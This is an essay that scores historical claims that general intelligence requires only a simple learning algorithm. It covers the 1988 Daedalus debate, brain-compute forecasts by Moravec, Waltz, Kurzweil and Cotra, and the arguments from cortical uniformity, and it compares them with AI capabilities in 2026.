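# The track record of early claims that general intelligence needs only a simple algorithm

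## The claim, its rivals and how to score it

The simple-algorithm claim is that a short, general learning program, given enough computing power and experience, is enough for general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across most of the intellectual tasks people can do. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued for it between the 1980s and the 2000s. Others replied that the mind is a large collection of special parts, or mostly a store of knowledge, and that no such program exists. The dispute recurs throughout *Artificial Intelligence*, the Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. At the time, neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, had just come back into fashion after years out of favor, and they were still tiny.

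### Master Program, gadget or many mechanisms

In the Daedalus essay "Much Ado About Not Very Much", the Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam started from the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinkerer who tries out spare parts and now and then gets something that works. If evolution programmed people that way, human intelligence may consist of billions of small fixes with no overall design. Putnam thought AI researchers had wavered between looking for a "Master Program" and accepting that AI is "one damned thing after another". Without a Master Program, the number of fixes could be astronomical, and then "we may never get very far in terms of simulating human intelligence". He made an exception for relatively closed fields, such as theorem proving in pure mathematics.

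Putnam doubted that there is a Master Program because of the problem of induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Logicians have a satisfactory set of rules for deduction but nothing comparable for induction. Suppose that nobody who has ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. We still wouldn't expect an Inuit speaker to lose the language on entering, because we know other things about languages and buildings. A machine would need that background knowledge too. Programmers could write it all in by hand, which Putnam expected to take generations if it was possible at all, or they could build a device that learns it from people, as a child does. He thought only the second project deserved to be called artificial intelligence, but it required the machine to learn a human language, which raised the same difficulty. Either much of language is innate, as the linguist Noam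 Chomsky held, or some "topic-neutral" method of learning is enough for language and everything else. Putnam allowed that the optimists might be right that such a method is enough. But he could not see anyone "who has any interesting ideas about how the topic-neutral learning strategy works", and he suggested that *Daedalus* hold its AI issue until someone did.

The journal's next volume on AI came out in 2022. In its introduction, *Getting AI Right*, Manyika (2022) quoted Putnam's challenge and attributed most of the change since then to the success of machine learning. Awkwardly for Putnam, a promising idea was already in print. A footnote to another essay in the 1988 issue, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, describes backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks. But nobody in 1988 had evidence that it would work on more than small problems.

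Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, replied in the same issue of Daedalus that Putnam had left out the most plausible case. He built on a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had made at a debate in 1978: psychology could turn out to be like engineering. The mind might be a crystal, with a few deep laws behind it, or chaos, with no laws at all. Between these is the mind as gadget, a designed object with some elegant mechanisms and some makeshift fixes, which one comes to understand by taking it apart. Biologists find that sort of mixture elsewhere in nature, so it could exist in the brain too. On this view, a mind with several thousand distinct parts would have no Master Program, but engineers might still build such a mind.

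Dennett also objected to the method. He said philosophers tend to treat AI projects like attempts to square the circle, when their proofs of impossibility rest on assumptions that may not hold. He thought it better to build the systems and see. Putnam replied in the notes to his own essay that he had offered no proof of impossibility. He also called "the mind as chaos" a nonsensical description of his view, since an astronomical number of modifications could still have a good deal of order in them. Their positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree mostly about how many separate mechanisms intelligence needs and how much of it a few of them account for.

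Seymour Papert of MIT criticized both main research camps in his Daedalus essay. He and Minsky had earlier written *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of simple neural networks that many readers took as proof that the approach was a dead end. Allen Newell, a leader of the rule-writing school, hoped to express all knowledge in one kind of program, while neural-network researchers, who called themselves "connectionists", hoped for universal mechanisms made of neuron-like units. Papert thought both were making a category error, because a common underlying mechanism does not explain everything built on it, just as the origin of life in a primeval soup does not explain how a tiger looks. He expected the field to give up the search for universal mechanisms and study the differences between kinds of knowing.

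Papert also doubted that networks would scale. One celebrated network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn whether two binary digits differ. All the recent theory rested on toy problems like this one, nobody had shown that performance would hold up at realistic size, and he warned that networks "scale very badly". That forecast about machines has failed. In 2022 Manyika described language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers as the most impressive recent advance in the field. Papert's point about explanation has held up better, because engineers can build a working system out of one repeated mechanism and still be unable to say how it plays chess.

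### Four questions in one

The simple-algorithm claim contains at least four questions, and a person can be right on one and badly wrong on another. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one.

Michael Nielsen discussed an unusually concrete version of the claim in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In this version, a program of up to a thousand lines could implement artificial intelligence. Nielsen did not believe that anyone would ever find such a program, but he thought researchers would do better work if they acted as though one existed. A limit on length also has to specify what is counted, because the code that does the learning may be very short even when the finished system, with everything it has learned, is enormous.

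Another question is how much the system learns and how much evolution or the designers build in. David Waltz, a computer scientist who also wrote for the 1988 Daedalus, thought an intelligent machine would have to learn much of its structure, because hand coding would be too slow and unreliable for the whole job. But he disagreed with the simple-algorithm claim. Given how much organisation infants have at birth, he found it very unlikely that a large, randomly connected network could learn the organisation of an entire mind.

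Even with the right learning program, a bigger version trained on more data might only do the same things slightly better, or the missing abilities might arrive with size. Daniel Hillis, who designed a computer with 65,536 processors, came nearest to the second view among the Daedalus authors already mentioned. He had used simulated evolution to breed very efficient programs for sorting numbers, and he could not explain in detail how they worked. He thought intelligence might emerge from simple rules in the same way, with the builder understanding only a little of it. Even so, he guessed that the result would be a substrate that people would then have to fill with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. That sounds rather like a language model, although Hillis admitted that he was relying more on hope than on the odds.

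The last question is when general intelligence will arrive, which depends on the price of hardware, how much money investors put in and how many people work on the problem. None of these has much to do with whether the program is short.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network is, in practice, a long arithmetic calculation carried out by simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight. As Papert explained in Daedalus, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results, and the total determines how strongly the unit responds. The weights are most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. A network that compares two binary digits can work with about ten parameters.

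A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and set all the weights at random. Then they feed in a fragment, say "The capital of France is", and the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. The original text continues with "Paris". An untrained network that chooses among 100,000 tokens gives the right one a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

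error = −ln(p)

This comes to about 11.5 for the untrained network. The error falls to 2.3 if the probability of "Paris" rises to 10%, and to about 0.1 if it rises to 90%.

The learning rule is the procedure that turns this error into a change in the system. For each weight w, the computer works out how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight moved a little, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

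new w = old w − (step size × slope of the error with respect to w)

This is gradient descent, and backpropagation is an efficient way to compute all the slopes. The computer then repeats the procedure on more text, which for a large model amounts to trillions of tokens. Grammar, geography and the usual steps of a proof all help to predict the next token, so the weights come to encode them without a programmer entering them. Developers call this stage pretraining. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

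A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but rather poor at helping people. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions. Developers address this with post-training. They train the network further on examples of good answers, then on people's comparisons of answers, and then on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and software, with a numerical reward for success. Each stage still changes the weights in small steps, but the error signal comes from a different source.

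### What AI can do in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid (The Innovation Insights, *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification*, 2026). Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger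 than the one OpenAI had released in September.

These results are astonishing, but they count for less against Putnam because he made an exception for theorem proving. Breadth is a better test. Putnam described a famous AI researcher who boasted of a program that understood children's stories, though its programmers had to revise it for each new story. A current language model can answer questions about a story that nobody prepared it for, then translate the story or write a program that turns it into a game.

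AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a lower bound on what current models can do. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. ARC-AGI-3, which is about as close as anyone has come to a test of topic-neutral learning, requires the model to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and reach it without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. It scored lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), where the model works through a command line, and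 on AutomationBench (41.4%).

Reliability is the more serious gap. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still refuse to call the model generally intelligent, puts the length of task that Astra can complete alone at 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Astra can also invent useful notation in a strange environment, but it discards the notation afterwards instead of building on it in the next task. The article also mentions an AI that managed a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

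Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in September, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. As AGI Society pointed out, neither man named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) soon gathered objections from Australian specialists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observed that the term's meaning had shifted since its use in technical papers. After the Riemann proof, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence was beginning.

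Huxiu distinguished four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value, efficiency of learning, the profile of cognitive abilities and the acceleration of research. It concluded that the disagreement itself shows AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. This seems wrong, since people who mean four different things by a word will keep disagreeing whatever the machine does.

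If general intelligence means learning and performing well across most intellectual tasks, current AI systems largely meet the performance requirement, at least with moderate reliability. It is much less clear whether they can keep learning over months in a job, as a new employee does. A verdict on an old claim about one particular ability, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar story, can therefore be final, but a verdict on a claim that a given method would or would not reach general intelligence has to be provisional.

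### Scoring old claims

The first risk in scoring these claims is relying on paraphrase. Putnam's own sentence contains an "if" and a "may" and makes an exception for mathematics, but anyone who knew him only through Dennett's reply would think he had ruled out AI in advance, and would mark him wrong. A fair score therefore uses the author's own words from the time, with their date, rather than opponents' summaries or the author's later recollections.

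A forecast's argument and its date need separate scores. Waltz, for instance, expected affordable hardware with the power of a brain by about 2017 but thought the software would arrive well after that, so a single score would combine two different predictions. A forecaster can also name the right decade for reasons unrelated to what happened, which earns credit for the date but gives no reason to trust the same argument again.

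Some claims have to be marked "unscorable". Neural Networks and Deep Learning repeats one by the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in a quarrelsome debate in the 1980s that some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". The remark gives no date and doesn't specify the developments, and nobody knows how to count Nobel-sized ideas. Claims that something will never happen, by contrast, can be proved wrong but never fully confirmed. Nielsen's bet against a thousand-line program, for example, would lose if somebody produced the program.

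Putnam's conditional shows why the four questions need separate marks. He said that without a Master Program, AI might never get very far. AI has got very far. That could mean that something like a Master Program exists, as the simple-algorithm claim would predict, or that the conditional was false and engineers have built Dennett's gadget through patient work on a great many parts. Benchmark scores and proofs fit either conclusion. Choosing between them requires examining how the systems work inside and how much of their ability comes from the short program.

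## The argument from the brain's computing power

One argument for the simple-algorithm claim is based on a forecast of when computers will match the brain's computing power. Its proponents estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, then extrapolate the falling price of computing to find the year in which an affordable machine will match it. Machine intelligence should arrive at about that time. The calculation leaves out the learning program, so anyone who makes this prediction must also assume that the program will be fairly easy to find once the hardware exists. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the argument for three decades, beginning as a student at Stanford, where he wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled his early hope that a big enough computer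 would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms".

### From a retina to a brain

Moravec set out the calculation in full in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He needed a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers could already reproduce, and he chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It has about a million output fibers. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

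1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter, the total is

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume gives a factor of only 1,000, which puts the brain at 10¹² instructions per second. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he scaled by weight, counted only the part of the retina that processes images, and got a factor of 75,000. After rounding, this gave the same answer as his earlier estimate by volume. All these methods assume that brain tissue used for planning does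 roughly the same sort of work as tissue that detects edges.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. First, if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes. Computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so that much memory would correspond to about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). Second, he considered Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which would have required about 3 million MIPS on a general-purpose computer, or one-thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth.

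But nobody had measured that efficiency, and better programs soon undermined the comparison. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at grandmaster strength on a mobile phone while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. The number of positions a machine had to examine each second to play at that level had fallen by a factor of about 10,000 in twelve years, although human brains had not changed.

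Moravec based his date on a computer costing about $1,000, because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. In 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. At those rates, they would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2033, 2024 or 2016, respectively. Moravec expected home computers to get there before 2030.

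When computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's power changes this kind of forecast relatively little. If Moravec's figure for the brain was a hundred times too low, the predicted date moves later by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year, and by about thirteen if it doubles every two years.

Moravec also offered an explanation for why AI had achieved so little by then. *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, points out that AI researchers used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Budgets had fallen as fast as computers improved, so a typical program had run at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which he rated as the brainpower of an insect. In the 1990s the available power rose, and learning began to replace handcrafting. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading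 printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, the best ones learned from examples. This observation has held up better than the retina calculation, since a similar shift to learning later happened in speech, vision and translation.

### How the estimates moved

By his own account, Moravec estimated in 1974 that the brain performs 10¹² operations per second. The price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold each decade and Intel had just put a computer on a chip, so he imagined connecting a million of these chips. He thought this would take about ten years and a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. Colleagues found even this estimate of the brain's speed absurdly high, and his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already sufficient. By the end of the 1970s Moravec was predicting about twenty years,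 provided AI got the sort of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he introduced the retina calculation, raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹³ and moved the date to 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he switched from counting neurons to measuring volume, which gave 10¹⁴, and his predicted date settled at about 2030.

It is easy to make this look like a forecast that recedes as one approaches it. But the two early dates depended on a crash program that no government funded, so they are unscorable. Once Moravec dropped that condition, his date stayed near 2030 for twenty years, although his estimate of the brain went up tenfold in the meantime. His book *Mind Children* (1988) gave two dates for 10¹³ operations per second: before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. (His 2004 recollection has $10,000 for the second machine, a small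 example of why the original text matters.)

David Waltz made a similar calculation in his 1988 essay for Daedalus. Hillis's computer, the Connection Machine, cost $4 million and handled about 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second. By Jack Schwartz's estimate, the brain handles some 20 million times as much, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits a second. Waltz assumed a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers of the time. That would buy five Connection Machines, which together would still be 4 million times slower than the brain. At the thousandfold increase per decade that the American defense research agency was aiming for, the gap would close by 2012. Memory would take until about 2017 to come within the budget, because matching the brain's 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988 and the price was falling tenfold every five years.

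Waltz did not claim that computing power would be enough. He thought that "building the hardware may be the easiest part" and that the software would come later. He thought even a machine with the right power and initial structure might need twenty years to grow up, as people do, and researchers would probably have to try more than once.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became the best-known popularizer of these extrapolations, gave bolder dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this level by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2020. He thought much of the software would come from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level machine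 intelligence for 2029, as measured by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

The three men's estimates of the brain's computing power differed widely. Waltz's figure is more than 20,000 times Moravec's, even if each of Moravec's instructions counts as 32 bits.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and AI, measures chips in bit-operations per second, meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, companies got an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second for each dollar they spent on AI chips. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a little more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Nvidia's P100 chip, launched in 2016, provided 1/37 as much computing per dollar as the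 company's current GB300, so a thousand dollars then bought only a few percent of Moravec's estimate.

| Forecast | Brain's computing power | Price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations/s | $10 million, before 2010 | Virginia Tech did it for about $6 million by 2004 |
| Waltz, 1988 | 7 × 10¹⁹ bits/s | $20 million, by 2012 | About the end of 2025, after inflation |
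| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions/s | $1,000, before 2030 | About 2025, counting only the chip |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations/s | $1,000, by about 2020 | Still about a hundredfold short at the end of 2025 |

These comparisons are rough. Buyers can't purchase $1,000 worth of a data-center chip, Epoch AI's figures are theoretical peaks, and an 8-bit multiplication does less than a general-purpose instruction. But the pattern would hold even if the figures were off by a factor of a few in either direction.

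Computing power per dollar grew more slowly after the 1990s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, found that it doubled about every two and a half years. Since 2023 the doubling time has been about 1.7 years, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a jump as a new generation of chips took over. Kurzweil had extrapolated annual doubling, and his forecast was wrong. Moravec's was about right because he had allowed three decades and because manufacturers began to build chips specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks.

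### Running a mind and training one

Affordable hardware with roughly the brain's computing power did arrive in the 2020s, along with AI that can do a large part of people's intellectual work. This only partly supports the argument, because a figure in operations per second measures the computing needed to run a finished mind, not the computing needed to produce it. The two quantities have turned out to be very different.

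Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's brain. For training, the natural comparison is a childhood. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain of Moravec's size would perform

10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²² operations

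before adulthood. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, over 300 times as many, and xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of September 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. One machine with the power of Moravec's brain would need about 160,000 years to get through it.

Developers have stopped publishing the figures for newer models, but outsiders can estimate them from the hardware. A calculation posted under *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, starts from 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Three months at 40% of that rate gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for a leading model of 2026.

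Moravec did distinguish between training a machine and running it. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he wrote that a robot, unlike an animal, need not learn for itself, because one machine can learn and others can copy the result. He imagined "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, working through large sets of training examples under human supervision. Companies now make AI in much this way, but the ratio he imagined was far too small. The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026), SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 30 million times Moravec's estimate for the human brain.

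By Waltz's numbers, twenty years at 7 × 10¹⁹ bits per second is about 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations on 8-bit numbers, only roughly four times the outside estimate for a leading model of 2026. The closeness is probably luck, because the same method with Moravec's figure for the brain gives an answer almost 100,000 times smaller, and nothing known in 1988 could have shown which figure to use.

Moravec also misjudged who would pay. He saw no reason to spend "a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" on a single artificial human, since ordinary humans were plentiful and cheap. A trained model can be copied, as he himself noted, so a company can sell its work to millions of customers at the same time and spend vastly more on training than any one worker would cost. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000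 times. Most of that growth came from using more chips for longer, and only a small part from cheaper chips, so training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

The AI Apollo program that Moravec had hoped for in 1974 eventually happened, with private money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research computing, because most experiments never become products. In that sense Moravec was right that large computers would be a platform for finding the algorithms. But when this began depended on investors, and had little to do with how much computing power $1,000 could buy.

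### Lizards by 2010

Moravec's other forecasts were about robots, which he expected to develop through roughly the same stages as animals. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people with abilities similar in many ways to a lizard's. They would run at about 5,000 MIPS, and owners could program them for almost any simple chore, such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages or taking out the garbage. A mouselike generation would learn from reward and punishment, and a monkeylike one would rehearse its actions in simulation. Only the last generation, which he expected by 2040 with a humanlike 100 million MIPS, would be able to abstract and generalize.

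Ordinary desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but the robots Moravec predicted did not follow. The commercially successful robot of that decade was a small disc that vacuumed floors, and nobody could buy one that also dusted and took out the garbage. Moravec had written in the same article that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, people would find particular animal or human skills that robots still lacked once their computers were powerful enough. Computers reached the level he equated with a lizard's brain, and robots still lacked such skills.

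Part of the trouble is what people now call Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers find it comparatively easy to match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, and very hard to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. *The Universal Robot* explains this by evolution. Seeing and moving are ancient skills that natural selection has refined in almost every animal, so we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. In his 1998 article, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that a flood of computing power slowly covers. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks.

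In 2026 the paradox still describes machines quite well. Levent Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and Epoch AI reported that a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August acknowledged the use of AI. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, which is a success for machine perception. But a household robot that can tidy and clean an unfamiliar home without help is still not an ordinary product. One of the abilities Moravec expected machines to acquire last did come early. Language models can hold a fluent and tactful conversation on almost any subject, and they learned to do so without a body. They also abstract and generalize, which Moravec expected only from the last generation of robots.

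A difference in training data explains this order better than evolution does. People have written down trillions of words, including a great deal of conversation, and this text was already available in libraries and on the internet. Hardly anyone has recorded what their fingers do while they fold a shirt, so somebody has to collect the data for housework. Moravec came close to this explanation in a reply to commentators that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published. He thought that human intuition takes "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

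### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, corrected the most obvious fault in the argument by applying the biological comparison to training. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then asked when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would together make that training feasible. Epoch AI, in an explanation of the framework, described computing power as the key bottleneck.

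Cotra used biology to make several estimates of the computing needed for training, and divided her probability among them. The lowest was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computing nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the probability to estimates in between, which were for a neural network of roughly brain size. For these she multiplied the number of training examples such a network would need by the computing each example takes.

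The second number depends on what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how long the system has to act before it finds out how well it did. A lesson in predicting the next word takes about a second, so if each lesson is instead a year-long project, it takes a year of the network's running time and the total grows by a factor of tens of millions. Cotra gave the biological anchors 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

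Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reported the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) summarized it as about a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By then she had moved her personal median earlier, to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, thought the whole approach was hopeless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that when general intelligence arrives depends on three things: the supply of computing power, how fast knowledge of algorithms improves, and how much computing power it takes to build a mind at any given level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and people know almost nothing about the third. A precise forecast of the supply of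 computing power is therefore no help without knowledge of the other two.

He added that the brain's own consumption is no guide to the minimum. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do more efficiently in sequence, and he estimated that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the physical limit. The chess program on the phone is a good example of his point, as is a design that most developers have since adopted, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, using one parameter in eight gives the same benefit as about three times more computing power.

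Yudkowsky's history is less reliable than his logic. His essay opens with Moravec announcing in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010, a forecast Moravec did not make. In *Mind Children*, 2010 is the date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain. According to the section's heading, human equivalence was forty years away, which means 2028. Yudkowsky does credit Moravec with predicting the supercomputer, and says it arrived in 2008, but Moravec had reported several such machines by the early 2000s.

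Moravec's predicted date stayed roughly the same as it drew closer. It was about forty years off in 1988 and about thirty in 1998, and it would be only a few years off now. This differs from Yudkowsky's prediction, as Alexander paraphrases it, that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts general intelligence thirty years away. Yudkowsky declared this method of forecasting a failure in 2021, before Moravec's and Kurzweil's main dates, which fall between 2028 and 2030.

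The five years since have partly supported both sides of the later dispute. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with having "nailed the scaling hypothesis" and predicted the current boom, and few forecasters in 2020 took growth in training compute as seriously as she did. But her median now looks late. Leading models have used about 10²⁷ operations in training, a thousand times the childhood anchor but far below most of the others, and they already do research mathematics. Her main error seems to have been assuming long horizons. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with further training on problems that a program can check, can now complete some tasks that take people many hours, and they did not need millions of year-long training episodes to do so.

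Yudkowsky, who expected AI earlier than Cotra did, was right that nobody could tell in advance which anchor to use. The candidates spanned seventeen orders of magnitude, and researchers narrowed them down only by building the systems. Kurzweil's record also supports Yudkowsky. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020, which is still far off by his own measure. He also expected engineers to get the software by copying the brain, and they did not. Yet his date for human-level AI, 2029, now looks like one of the better ones anyone gave. If the date can do so well after its premises have failed, the premises were not what made it a good forecast.

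## The argument from a uniform cortex and a small genome

Two other arguments from biology are meant to show that the learning program would be short, which Moravec's calculation gave no reason to believe. The first is that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, looks much the same everywhere, so perhaps it runs the same program everywhere. The second is that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so the brain must grow from something more compact.

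### One circuit, repeated

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, found that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's touch cortex respond to the same kind of stimulus. He called such a stack a column. In 1978 he extended the idea to the whole cortex, writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex, or sensory about the sensory cortex (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, local circuits do much the same work throughout the cortex, and an area handles vision because its input comes from the eyes. Part of the evidence was that anatomists had found about 110 neurons in a narrow cylinder of tissue almost wherever they looked, as Haueis's *The life of the cortical column* recounts.

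Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded Palm Computing, based a plan for building intelligent machines on this idea. MIT had rejected his application in 1981, when its AI researchers saw no need to study brains. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins and Blakeslee called Mountcastle's paper the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and concluded that every region of cortex runs a "single powerful algorithm". They argued that a system of such regions, connected in a suitable hierarchy and given a stream of input, will learn about its surroundings. One of their better arguments is that experience must have produced the patch of adult visual cortex that specializes in written letters, because writing is too recent for evolution to have built a region for it.

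The word "algorithm" is Hawkins's. Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle claimed only a similar processing function. Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), allows that columns in different large areas may differ in cell types, connections and how they process signals. This position is much weaker than the one Hawkins took from him.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the Google Brain research team in 2011, brought the idea to its largest audience through lectures and a very popular online course, in which he called it the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. Researchers at the time wrote separate programs for vision, speech and language, with features that specialists had designed by hand. Ng reasoned that if the same brain tissue can learn to see or hear depending on its input, one learning program might replace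 them all.

Later anatomical research has weakened the case for the column. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, seven decades of research have not found clear boundaries between columns. Rats and squirrels have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, but these neurons are not grouped into columns as they are in cats. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* gives a count of 270 neurons per cylinder in the primary visual cortex of primates, and reports that recent work does not support a uniform cortex. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, which proposes a common circuit, covers only sensory areas, because the frontal cortex seems to compute differently.

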